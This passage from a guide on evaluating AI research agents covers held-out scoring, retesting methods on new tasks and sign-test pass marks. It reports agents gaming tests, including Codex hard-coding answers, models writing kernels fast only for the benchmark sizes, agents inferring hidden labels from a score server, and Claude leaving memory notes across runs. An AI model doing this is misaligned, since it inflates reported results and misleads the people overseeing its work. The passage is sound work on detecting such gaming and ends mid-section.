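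Tiny test sets can also inflate scores by chance. The smallest datasets have 100 rows, only 20 of which are for the public test. On the coin-flip task, an agent that tried ten unrelated methods and kept the one that did best on those 20 rows would score about 67% on them on average but 50% on new data, even if it never read the answers. The two judges agreed least on this task, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the judges tolerating different amounts of noise.

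A gap doesn't show intent, either, because a flexible model can find near-copies without the agent having planned to use them. But agents often knew about the shortcut, and in 291 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged, the agent's text identified it and presented it as a successful method. Adding an instruction against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, so the held-out score was still necessary.

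### Agents pressed to raise a public score

People who use research agents often ask repeatedly for a better score. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) tested the effect of this pressure over several rounds in a pilot experiment with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both exploited the public score in all ten runs. GPT-5.4 first did so after 1.4 rounds on average and Opus 4.6 after 3.6, usually after several ordinary attempts. GPT-5.4 also judged whether exploitation had occurred, but people inspected every case it flagged and agreed.

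The public score reached 100% in every run, while average accuracy on private data stayed near 81%. A perfect score on a noisy task is suspicious even without the private data. If the public score had been 90%, interpreting a 19-point gap would require a reference method. The agent also can't use the public score to tell good versions from bad ones when both score 100%.

The larger benchmark that followed, AgentPressureBench, includes a task on telling leaf species apart, with 50 public and 49 private examples. Sets that small can expose the blatant cases in the pilot but not much else.

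### Predictions written down before the runs

People can explain away unexpected results on a sealed test unless they have stated their expectations in advance. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) stated theirs in advance for a real app that checks whether someone has memorized the Quran. The agents had to write a program that takes a rough speech-recognition transcript, works out which verses the person recited, and splits the text by verse. The program also had to reject recordings with no recitation. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

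In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked on. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.007 over three runs and Anthropic's Claude Code 0.078, an apparent tenfold win for Codex. However, the failure report printed the expected verses. Claude Code wrote no verse numbers into its programs, but Codex wrote 19 to 41 directly into each of its own, including a lookup that matched one garbled transcript to its answer.

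For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues split the recordings into 151 that the agents could work on and 107 sealed ones. They told the agents about the split, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and gave each run its own clean copy of the project. They predicted beforehand that Codex would have a much larger gap than Claude, that the ranking on sealed data would narrow or reverse, and that every run would still easily beat the program that rejects everything.

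| Run | Search error | Sealed error | Gap | Sealed error, leaving out rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.079 |

The first prediction came true, with an average gap of 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. But the result depends on a single recording. The second Codex run wrongly accepted one of the only two sealed recordings that contained no recitation, which lowered that component of its score by 0.5. Without this component, Codex's average gap is about 0.064, barely larger than Claude's. The custodian should therefore report the parts of a combined score separately and be wary of any part that depends on a handful of examples.

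The same table shows why you can't rank methods by their gap. With rejections left out, Codex's programs had the larger gap but the lower sealed error, averaging 0.085 against Claude's 0.121. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's work to generalize poorly to the sealed data, and they credit their written predictions with making that mistake clear. Codex's extra rounds of polishing brought its search error close to zero without hurting its results on the sealed data. No hard-coded verse numbers turned up this time, but four things had changed at once, so the study can't show which change stopped them.

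A collaborator also ran Cursor, another coding agent, which stopped after five to nine experiments and did little tuning. All three of its programs did better on the sealed recordings than on the ones it had worked on, by 0.06 to 0.08, so the sealed recordings may have been slightly easier. If so, the gaps in the table understate the overfitting. This is weak evidence, because Cursor's errors were several times larger than those of the other two agents and nobody had fixed which model it ran on.

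The company's existing hand-built program, used as a reference, scored 0.760 on the sealed recordings, against 0.079 for the best agent's program (lower is better). Most of that difference comes from a single recording. The old program missed one of the two rejections, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that, the comparison is 0.26 against 0.079. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the winner by its sealed score, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is, but a threefold advantage is too large for that choice to explain.

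Separate runs of the same experiment contaminated each other. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared version history, and Claude twice saved notes to its long-term memory for "future runs". Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated attempts, published their logs, and repeated the attempts from clean copies. Repeats of a method over several seeds need the same separation to be independent.

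### Gaps that come from the choice of hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* has the widest range of gaps between practice and hidden scores. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at every task, and an isolated program scored the frozen results on both practice and hidden cases. On the 21 tasks where both scores were possible, the hidden score was 18 points lower on average, with a 95% interval of 16.0 to 19.3. The gap depended heavily on how the hidden cases related to the practice ones.

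| Practice cases | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 points |

On five of the nine tasks with similar cases, including the chess puzzles, the gap was at most 3.1 points. On the two tasks that required transfer to new machines or new regions, it was 67 and 70 points. In the task about new machines, an agent builds a method for detecting faulty bearings from vibrations, and every submission scored perfectly on the practice data but far worse on the new machines. *OWE-Bench* warns that gaps like these are expected and aren't overfitting. Without the two transfer tasks, the figure in the last row falls to 9.0 points.

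Gaps can also be large when the practice and hidden cases are similar. In one task, agents had to compress a stream of database changes, and the gap was 54 points although both sets of cases came from the same source. About one software attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

Comparing models on the same tasks shows how far one model's gap exceeds the others'. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35.1 points, 18.8 more than the average of the other thirteen models, with an interval of 8.3 to 30.0. In one task, it had to rebuild machine parts from drawings. Its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly, but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. If the benchmark had used only the practice cases, Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. The other models also overfit to some extent, so 18.8 points probably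 underestimates how much Argon overfit.

A large gap makes the practice score a worse guide to which version to keep. *OWE-Bench* measured this by choosing one of a model's eight attempts by practice score. On average, the chosen attempt beat a random one by 6.4 points, about half the gain from picking with hindsight. The larger the gap on a task, the less of that gain the practice scores recovered, with a rank correlation of -0.81, where -1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering.

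Bespoke Labs uses a relative gap to compare models whose scores are far apart. It is

(V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

where V is a model's average validation score over time and T is its average score on the sealed tests. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 gives a relative gap of 17%, and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 50%, so a weak agent can look much more overfit than a strong one that lost the same amount. Bespoke Labs states that the gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. Its tasks do come with reference solutions, which set the scale of the scores, and running those on both sets would also supply the reference gap that the formula lacks.

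### The version the agent threw away

A single score on hidden data can't show whether the agent replaced a better solution with a worse one. Checking this requires keeping every version, as Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did. Their paper, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether agents that remember earlier tasks do better than agents that start afresh. Each agent had 30 minutes per task and could submit many solutions. After the run, the researchers scored all of them on hidden data.

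In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to find a formula that fits noisy measurements. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. After about seven minutes, Kimi submitted a compact formula with an R² of 0.961 on the search data. It then kept adding small corrections until R² reached 0.99979, and submitted the result as its final answer. On the hidden data, the early formula scored 0.593 and the final one scored -1.354.

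Half of the hidden score came from inputs well outside the range of the agent's data, so some drop was expected. The early formula can serve as the reference method because it was scored on the same hidden inputs. Its score dropped by 0.37 and the final formula's by 2.35, so the excess gap is about 1.99. The corrections fitted the search data almost perfectly but gave nonsensical results outside its range, and Kimi could not have detected this from the search score.

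GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when forecasting an energy series. It kept adjusting the weights of several combined models, and its typical error on the search data fell from 0.453 to 0.417. On the hidden data, the error rose from 0.545 to 1.049, about twice that of a fresh agent's final model. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed good practice by testing itself on a later stretch of the series, but the hidden period behaved differently.

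Qin and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, and they don't represent the average. Agents in *OWE-Bench* were much better at choosing which version to submit, and their final version scored less than 2 points below the best from the same run. Still, a custodian loses little by storing every version the agent submits. Once the sealed result for the final version is public, the custodian can score the others to find out whether a late change lowered the score. If an earlier version scores higher, its sealed score is the best of many, so anyone who wants to claim that score has to test the version again on the second set of 3,000 photographs.

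## Retesting a discovered method on new datasets and tasks

The sealed photographs show how well the leaf agent's classifier does on more leaves from the same collection, but not whether the agent's training method would work for wheat or cassava. If the agent claims to have found a better way to train plant-disease classifiers in general, the custodian needs a fresh-task retest. This retest uses the frozen method to train new classifiers on collections the agent never worked on, then compares them with classifiers trained on the same data by the reference method. Those collections can also expose a shortcut that all the sealed photographs share, such as the white bench.

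Methods invented by human researchers often fail this kind of test. In the first three years of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, researchers proposed many modifications to it, but few caught on. To find out why, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, put more than 40 of them into one codebase and trained each with the same recipe. Most of the published gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between random seeds. The researchers suggested that a modification may help only in the setting where its inventors tried it, or may depend on details of their code.

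*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer modifications on models about five times larger and reached the same main conclusion. A custodian should therefore expect many of an agent's methods to fail a retest, and a failure on its own is not evidence that the agent cheated.

### Freezing the code, the recipe or the idea

The custodian can freeze a method in different forms, depending on what the agent claims. If the result is a finished program, the custodian runs it on new tasks. If it is a training recipe, the custodian keeps the code and settings and trains a new model on each new dataset. If the agent claims only that an idea works, such as cropping around the darkest spot, another programmer can implement it from the description, as Narang and colleagues did with the Transformer modifications. A successful retest of an idea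 supports the broadest claim, but a failure is harder to interpret because the programmer may have misunderstood the description.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, gave their research agent, Arbor, up to 48 hours to improve a search harness, the code that controls how a language model looks things up and settles on an answer. Arbor worked on 50 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions that require browsing the web. The team then tested the finished harness, unchanged, on two other question sets, HLE and DeepSearchQA.

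| Question set | Original harness | Arbor's harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 300 other questions | 45.3% | 67.7% | 22.3 points |
| HLE | 25.5% | 31.5% | 6.0 points |
| DeepSearchQA | 61.0% ± 6.8 | 69.0% ± 6.4 | 8.0 points |

The harness improved scores on both new sets, but by much less than on BrowseComp, and the evidence is thin. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, as elsewhere in the paper, the DeepSearchQA gain is about 1.5 standard errors. A harness with no real advantage would score higher on both new sets a quarter of the time by chance.

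Even so, the two new sets, HLE and DeepSearchQA, are cleaner evidence than the BrowseComp score because they had no influence on the harness. Arbor's algorithm accepts a change only if it raises the score on the 300 BrowseComp test questions, so the agent's choices depended partly on them. (The paper's account of the transfer experiment mentions only feedback from the 50 development questions, which doesn't match the algorithm.) Anthropic ran a similar retest on methods its automated researchers had found.

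A less demanding check is to keep the trained model and score it on new kinds of test data. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven language models acting as research agents, which could change the training data but not the training procedure. In one task, the agents prepared data for a model that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents. They saw its scores on five collections, and the researchers scored each run's best model on five hidden ones.

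| Training data chosen by | Visible collections | Hidden collections |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection (baseline) | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Human expert | 40.6 | 34.8 |
| Seven agents (range of averages) | 36.2 to 40.5 | 26.2 to 30.2 |

All seven agents beat random selection on the visible collections and did worse than it on the hidden ones. The agent with the best visible score, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the worst hidden score. Random selection is a weak baseline, so an agent that does worse than it has probably fitted its data to the visible collections. Improvement on the hidden collections was possible, since the expert gained on both groups.

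Yuan and colleagues compared all seven agents with a single training run of the baseline. If that run happened to score unusually well on the hidden collections, all seven agents would look worse at once. Their seven losses are therefore weaker statistical evidence than seven independent coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 128 chance.

The agents' gains did carry over on another task. The agents cleaned deliberately corrupted examples of function calls, and models trained on the cleaned data beat the baseline on an outside test by 2 to 4 points. Removing errors probably helps any model that calls functions, whereas choosing passages to suit five particular collections may not help with another.

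### Retuning and a fair baseline

A method's best settings often change with the task. A learning rate that suits 5,000 leaf photographs may be too high for 500 photographs of wheat. Before the retest, the custodian has to decide whether to keep the agent's settings or tune them again on each new task.

Keeping the method's original settings tests the stronger claim, that it works as delivered, and is the right choice if users won't have the time or data to tune. Retuning tests whether the method can work on the new task at all. If the custodian retunes, they should use a fixed number of trials on the new task's search data and save its sealed data for the final comparison.

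The baseline needs as many tuning trials as the agent's method. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of one point. If the custodian could identify the best of 20 random settings exactly, that setting would be about 1.9 points better than an average one. Tuning only the agent's method would then give it that lead even if it were no better than the baseline. The same problem arises when one method does more work per example. Arbor's harness searches for each answer several times independently and compares the evidence, while the original harness was minimal. A fairer baseline would be the original harness with the same number of attempts.

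Training every method with the same recipe, as Narang and colleagues did, can still favour the original design if people developed the recipe for it. Giving each method the same small tuning budget avoids most of this bias but requires more training runs.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, built these safeguards into 140 research tasks covering 12 areas of machine learning. Each task asks an agent to improve one component, such as an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training), and scores the result in at least three settings. The benchmark controls the comparison in several ways:

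- Agents may edit only the component under study. They can change the settings that belong to the method, but the ones that every method shares, such as the number of passes through the data, must stay within fixed limits.
- Each task comes with at least three strong human methods, and the researchers accepted a task only if those methods reproduced their published performance in the benchmark's code.
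- If full-size training would cost too much, a smaller version has to rank the human methods in the published order.
- Where agents can change the model, a size limit stops them from raising the score with a bigger one.

The limit on model size was necessary. When Lyu and colleagues removed it, some agents beat the best human method just by submitting larger models.

On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so one low score reduces it sharply. A method that scores 60, 60 and 5 in three settings has an ordinary average of 42 but a geometric mean of 26.

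The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 across the 12 areas, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. Opus beat the human methods in two areas, robotics and optimisation. It had at most three test runs per task, and newer models have come out since, so these results are more useful for designing a retest than for judging what agents can do today.

Testing in several settings doesn't help if the agent can see all the scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the search systems only two of a task's three settings. One evolved a population of programs, and the other kept training its language model on the results. For both, the visible scores held steady or rose while the hidden score fell. So a custodian who lets the leaf agent practise on wheat and cassava will need another crop for the retest.

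### Kernels that were fast only on the tested sizes

A new task must differ from the old one in a way that matters for the claim, and the agent must not be able to prepare for it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows what happens otherwise, using 22 tasks, ten in scientific computing and twelve in cryptography. In each task, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each rewrote a starting GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, over several rounds. The instructions asked for kernels that worked in general, but the system kept a new version only if it scored better on a few known configurations, such as particular grid sizes. After the search, Gallego timed the winning kernel once on a configuration the search had not used.

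In 53 cases, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the known configurations. In 16 of these (30%), it gave wrong answers on the new configuration or was no longer at least 5% faster there. Gallego read the code of all 16 to find out why.

| Reason for the failure | Cases | Example: speed on known configurations | Same kernel on the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code only for the known configurations | 9 | 8.1 times the original | 0.9 times |
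| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
| A strategy that suited the known data | 3 | 6.9 times | 1.02 times |
| No room for improvement on the new configuration | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |

In the first example, every known configuration used the value 2 for one parameter. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast route for 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow one for all other values. GPT-5.5 gave a similar reason for a special route in another kernel, "since the benchmark sizes are already known". Nobody had told the models to game the test, but a change could win a round by helping only the known sizes.

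Reviewers could not find every special case by looking for suspicious conditions in the code. In one multiplication kernel, which had no such conditions, Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine that the program used three times in the known mode and fifteen times in the new one. The rewrite doubled the speed in the known mode, but in the new mode the extra copies of the routine used up the processor's fast storage, and the kernel ran at a third of its original speed.

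Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the withheld configuration, and four winning kernels contained a special code path for it. All four passed the retest with large speed-ups, including one of 15.7 times. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, all four code paths disappeared. The overall pass rate barely changed, but on one task GPT-5.5's result on the withheld configuration fell from 2.3 to 0.7 times the original speed.

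Gallego treats the 30% failure rate as a rate of gaming. But five of the 16 failures came from a strategy that suited the known data or from a lack of room for improvement, and four kernels that passed had special routes for the leaked configuration. Leaving out the five and adding the four gives 15 of 53, or 28%, so the figure is still about right. However, the study withheld only one configuration per task, so a kernel with several special routes could have passed by luck.

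Gallego's main advice is to vary something that the agent can't cover with a short list of cases. An agent can easily list the standard sizes and write a separate route for each. In one task the withheld data had a different statistical distribution, with a few very common values instead of an even spread, and no agent wrote a special route for that. If a leaf custodian announces a retest on "apple, grape, potato and tomato", the agent may write a separate rule for each crop. It is better to say only that the method must work on other crops and keep the choice of crops private.

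### Setting a pass mark

Suppose the custodian retests the leaf method on ten new crops and it beats the baseline on seven. The criterion for success should be set before anyone sees the results, and the sign test is a simple way to set it. If the method had no advantage, each crop would be like a fair coin flip. The chance of at least w wins on n tasks would then be the sum of C(n, i) / 2ⁿ for i from w to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks from n.

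Ten tasks have 1,024 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. One pattern has ten wins, ten have nine, and 45 have eight. The chance of eight or more wins is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, and of nine or more, 11/1,024, or 1.1%. These figures are one-sided because the custodian is asking only whether the method is better than the baseline.

More methods that work will also fail under a strict pass mark. The last column of the table shows how often a method would pass if it truly beat the baseline on 80% of tasks of this kind.

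| Pass mark | Chance of passing with no advantage | Chance of passing with a true win rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 7 of 10 | 17.2% | 88% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 80% |

At the usual 5% significance level, a method needs to win on nine of ten tasks to pass, and eight wins just misses. But that threshold would reject a useful method more often than not, so it is worth testing on 20 tasks if possible. With four tasks or fewer, even winning on every task can't reach the 5% level, because four wins out of four happen by luck 6.25% of the time.

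The percentages apply to a single method. If an agent submits 20 useless methods and the custodian passes each one that wins on at least eight crops, about one will pass on average. If the custodian requires nine wins, the average falls to about 0.2. The custodian can ask the agent to nominate one method, or require more wins as the number of methods grows.

The ten tasks also have to be independent. Ten crops photographed on the same white laboratory bench are closer to a single task, and a method that depends on the bench could beat the baseline on all of them. The custodian should take the crops from different sources and use a separate set of baseline runs for each.

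The sign test ignores the size of each gain or loss, so a method that gains 0.1 points on nine crops and loses 12 points on the tenth would pass a mark of nine wins. The custodian can add conditions, such as an average gain of at least one point and no loss greater than three points. The custodian should also decide how to count ties, and counting them as losses is the cautious choice.

### The retest in order

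1. The agent states its claim, including the kind of task on which the method should help.
2. The custodian freezes the method as code, a recipe or a written idea, and decides whether to allow retuning.
3. The custodian chooses new tasks that fit the claim, keeps them from the agent, and holds a few in reserve.
4. The custodian reruns the original task in the code for the retest, to confirm that the agent's method still shows its gain and the baseline still reaches its usual score.
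5. The custodian writes down the pass mark.
6. On each new task, both methods get the same number of tuning trials, if any, and the same number of random seeds. The custodian then scores them together on sealed data.
7. The custodian publishes the result for every task, including the losses.

### A self-improving agent on four outside benchmarks

A research agent can itself be retested. In Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a team at Weco AI had an agent rewrite the code of another research agent for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven that improved the average score on private data from a set of practice tasks. That score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, but the system had used it to choose among the rewrites, so it could not also serve as a sealed score.

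The researchers therefore ran the starting agent and the final one on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the final agent. For a stronger comparison, they also tested the company's production agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing. On each benchmark, all the agents used the same language model and had the same limit on money or steps.

| Benchmark | Tasks × runs | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
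|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 10 × 10 | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle contests) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 1 × 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The final agent beat the starting one by at least 2.5 standard errors on all four benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the four wins alone, because it accounts for the size of the gains and most of the benchmarks contain many tasks. The final agent clearly beat the human-built agent only on programming contests. The results on Kaggle contests and machine-learning research are too close to tell which agent is better.

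The weather result is the most interesting for a retest, because the practice tasks included nothing like it. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model, and the final agent found nearly the same improvement in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-built one found something comparable in at most one run each. Three runs of one task show only that the agent is reliable on that task, so a claim about scientific computing in general would need tests on other scientific problems.

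Srikanth and colleagues made the starting agent by cutting down an older system, and part of the gain came from fixing a defect in that agent. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt, and five runs on FML-Bench ended early because the prompt grew too long for the language model. The final agent used short summaries and never hit the limit. This was an improvement, but any engineer could have made it, so the human-built agent is a fairer baseline than the starting agent.

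The researchers also changed the language model inside the agent, which tests whether the rewrites suited only the model used to select them. With a larger budget, the final agent beat the starting one on the programming contests with all three models they tried. The gains were smaller on the Kaggle contests, where the two agents' scores were within one standard error of each other with the strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

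The private scores also helped during the search. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current agent on the scores agents could see but lost to it on the private ones, so selecting on visible scores alone would have kept them.

### Innocent reasons for a failed retest

A method can fail on new tasks even if the agent found it honestly and it works on the original task. The custodian can usually narrow down the cause with a few extra runs.

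| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| The new task leaves no room for improvement | Whether any other strong method beats the baseline there |
| The new test set is too small | Whether the margin of error includes the original gain |
| The settings don't suit the new task | Whether the gain returns after equal retuning |
| A programmer made a mistake when moving the method | Whether the original gain reappears in the new code |
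| The method helps only on certain kinds of task | Whether the wins and losses follow a pattern that holds on further tasks |
| The agent overfit the original data | Whether the gain also shrinks on sealed data from the original task |

The kernel study has two clear cases in which the withheld test left little room for improvement. In one, Opus 4.7 had made a wave simulation 1.26 times as fast on a small grid, but on the larger withheld grid both the original kernel and the new one ran at 97% of the hardware's limit. In the other, the winning kernels of all three models gained only about 1% on the withheld size because memory speed limited every version. When methods with different designs all stop at the same score, the cause is more likely the task than the methods. The custodian should replace such a task in the next round, but still count it in this one unless the rules written beforehand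 say otherwise.

Many apparent failures are caused by small test sets. Suppose the leaf method beat its baseline by 5 points on the sealed photographs but by only 2 points on 500 photographs of wheat. If both methods score about 80% and their right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about -1.5 to 5.5 points, which includes both no gain and the full original gain. The custodian needs more photographs of wheat before calling the retest a failure.

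When a method does poorly on a new task, a mistake in moving it is the easiest cause to rule out, provided that the custodian reran the original task first. Without that check, the custodian can't tell whether the method is bad or was copied incorrectly. *MLS-Bench* applies the same check to its human methods.

A method that helps only on some tasks is harder to distinguish from one that merely fits its first dataset, but the sealed photographs from the original task can help. If the leaf method keeps its 5-point gain on them but gains nothing on wheat, it didn't merely fit the photographs used in the search. It may suit broad leaves with round spots, or it may depend on the white bench, which also appears in the sealed photographs. Testing it on broad leaves photographed in a field would distinguish these explanations.

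Stored versions can also show when a fault entered. In three of the kernel searches, Gallego later timed each new best kernel on the withheld configuration. In each, speed on that configuration followed the search score until a particular change. After that, the search score kept rising, but on the withheld configuration the kernels ran slower than the starting kernel or gave wrong answers. A sudden split like this points to the change that caused it. If the new task had no room for improvement, speed on it would stay flat throughout the search.

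Srikanth and colleagues tested kernels inside real model training. They counted a kernel as reward hacking, meaning a gain in the score without the intended benefit, if it was more than 2% faster on its own and either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up. By this rule, the starting agent's rate was 55% of 38 cases and the final agent's was 32%. But a kernel can also lose its speed-up in a larger program because other parts compete for memory. The rule only measures how often the speed-up failed to carry over, so someone has to read the code to learn whether the agent exploited the test.

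If the investigation changes the method or narrows the claim, for example to "works on broad-leaved crops", the custodian has to confirm the new method or claim on the reserved tasks, because the crops that prompted the change now count as search data.

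## A worked example: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Nearly every problem described so far came up in two studies that Anthropic published in 2026. In both, copies of its Claude models worked as research agents on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In the April study, the agents could request unlimited scores from a server, and they found several ways to cheat. In the August study, a partly overlapping team added a hidden benchmark and other safeguards.

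### A strong model with a weak teacher

People can often check the work of today's AI systems but may not be able to check that of much smarter ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem. A weak language model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

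Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher's score is the weak model's own accuracy, the student's is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% has a PGR of 0.25. Dividing by the gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies chance differences in accuracy. In this example, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05.

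The researchers used two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, so that a training run took less than two hours. They built three tasks: predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, judging whether a maths solution is correct, and judging whether a program is correct.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, sharing findings and code. They also had the researchers' code for the published methods, so they began roughly where the researchers had stopped. Each copy got a different, deliberately vague research direction, because without one they soon settled on similar ideas. In five days (800 hours of agent time), they reached a PGR of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000.

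### What the agents did with unlimited scores

Wen and colleagues removed all the labels from the agents' machines. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The researchers acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, because agents could submit as many times as they liked. The PGR of 0.97 was therefore measured on the same data that guided the agents' search.

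Some agents exploited the returned scores. In the extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. Each round added to the inflation that comes from picking the best of many scores. Agents also used the scores to work out some of the hidden answers.

Because the agents submitted predictions, they had the test questions, which caused another problem. Cioppa and colleagues had warned that participants who hold the test inputs can guess the labels. On the programming task, agents determined the labels without the teacher or the student by writing their own tests and running the programs to see which worked.

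According to Wen and colleagues, capping submissions stopped the cheating only at very strict limits, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways. Ten scores in 800 hours would be one for every 80 hours of work, and a one-bit server might have hindered the search less.

Anthropic says in its announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries. Even if they caught every one, 0.97 would still be the best of many honest attempts on the same data.

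### Shortcuts that survived a change of questions

The researchers had tried to remove shortcuts before the agents started. In the programming task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that a model couldn't score well by guessing from difficulty alone. The agents found other patterns. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the programming task, an agent could group programs by the language model that had written them and learn which groups contained more correct ones.

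Each task had an out-of-distribution split, a part of the test set chosen to differ from the training data. The maths split used problems from recent years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the programming split used harder problems than those in the training data. Methods that relied on shortcuts scored well on these splits too.

This probably happened because the splits changed the problems but not the patterns in the solutions. Suppose ten solutions to a maths problem include six that arrive at 42 and four that each make a different mistake. A rule that accepts the most common answer labels all ten correctly. The same rule works on a competition problem if the right solutions agree with each other and the wrong ones don't. Likewise, a language model that writes better programs than other models on easy problems will often do so on hard ones too. In the leaf project, the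 equivalent would be testing on a new crop photographed on the same white bench.

An out-of-distribution split therefore exposes a shortcut only if it changes something the shortcut depends on, and the custodian doesn't know in advance what that is. None of the human researchers predicted the cheating they saw, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every discovered idea on entirely new datasets.

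### Two new datasets and a production model

The researchers ran the main search on chat alone because they found that task the hardest to cheat on, and they kept maths and programming for retesting methods on fresh tasks. Those two datasets were too easy to cheat on during a search but well suited to the retest, because a method developed on chat preferences couldn't include a rule about the most common answer to a maths problem.

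Anthropic retested two of the agents' best methods on maths and programming, allowing new settings for each task but no changes to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. According to Anthropic, the programming score was still double the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on programming. It relied on the strong model's judgement before any training, and that judgement was much weaker for programs than for maths.

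The 0.94 on maths is good evidence that the best method's chat score was not mostly luck. Two tasks are too few for a sign test, but the method's lead on maths was very large, since most of the human-tuned methods had scored only about 0.2. The retest scores may be slightly high if the researchers chose the new settings using the same test data. Both methods would have passed a retest on maths alone.

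The last test was at production scale. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, using data on which chat replies people found more helpful. The method works in four steps:

1. It asks the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better, with several wordings and with the replies in both orders.
2. It estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on examples of each kind.
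3. It combines the two sources into corrected labels and trains the student on them.
4. It uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again, and repeats the training.

The best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the problem was in the first step, where the model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked the wrong way, by having the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. This is plausible but untested. A small experiment could check whether a better question produces stronger and more accurate preferences before another full training run.

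The two accounts differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while the full report calls it one of the top performers and gives its chat score as 0.78. If the full report is right, the production test provides little evidence for or against the method that scored 0.97.

### The August redesign

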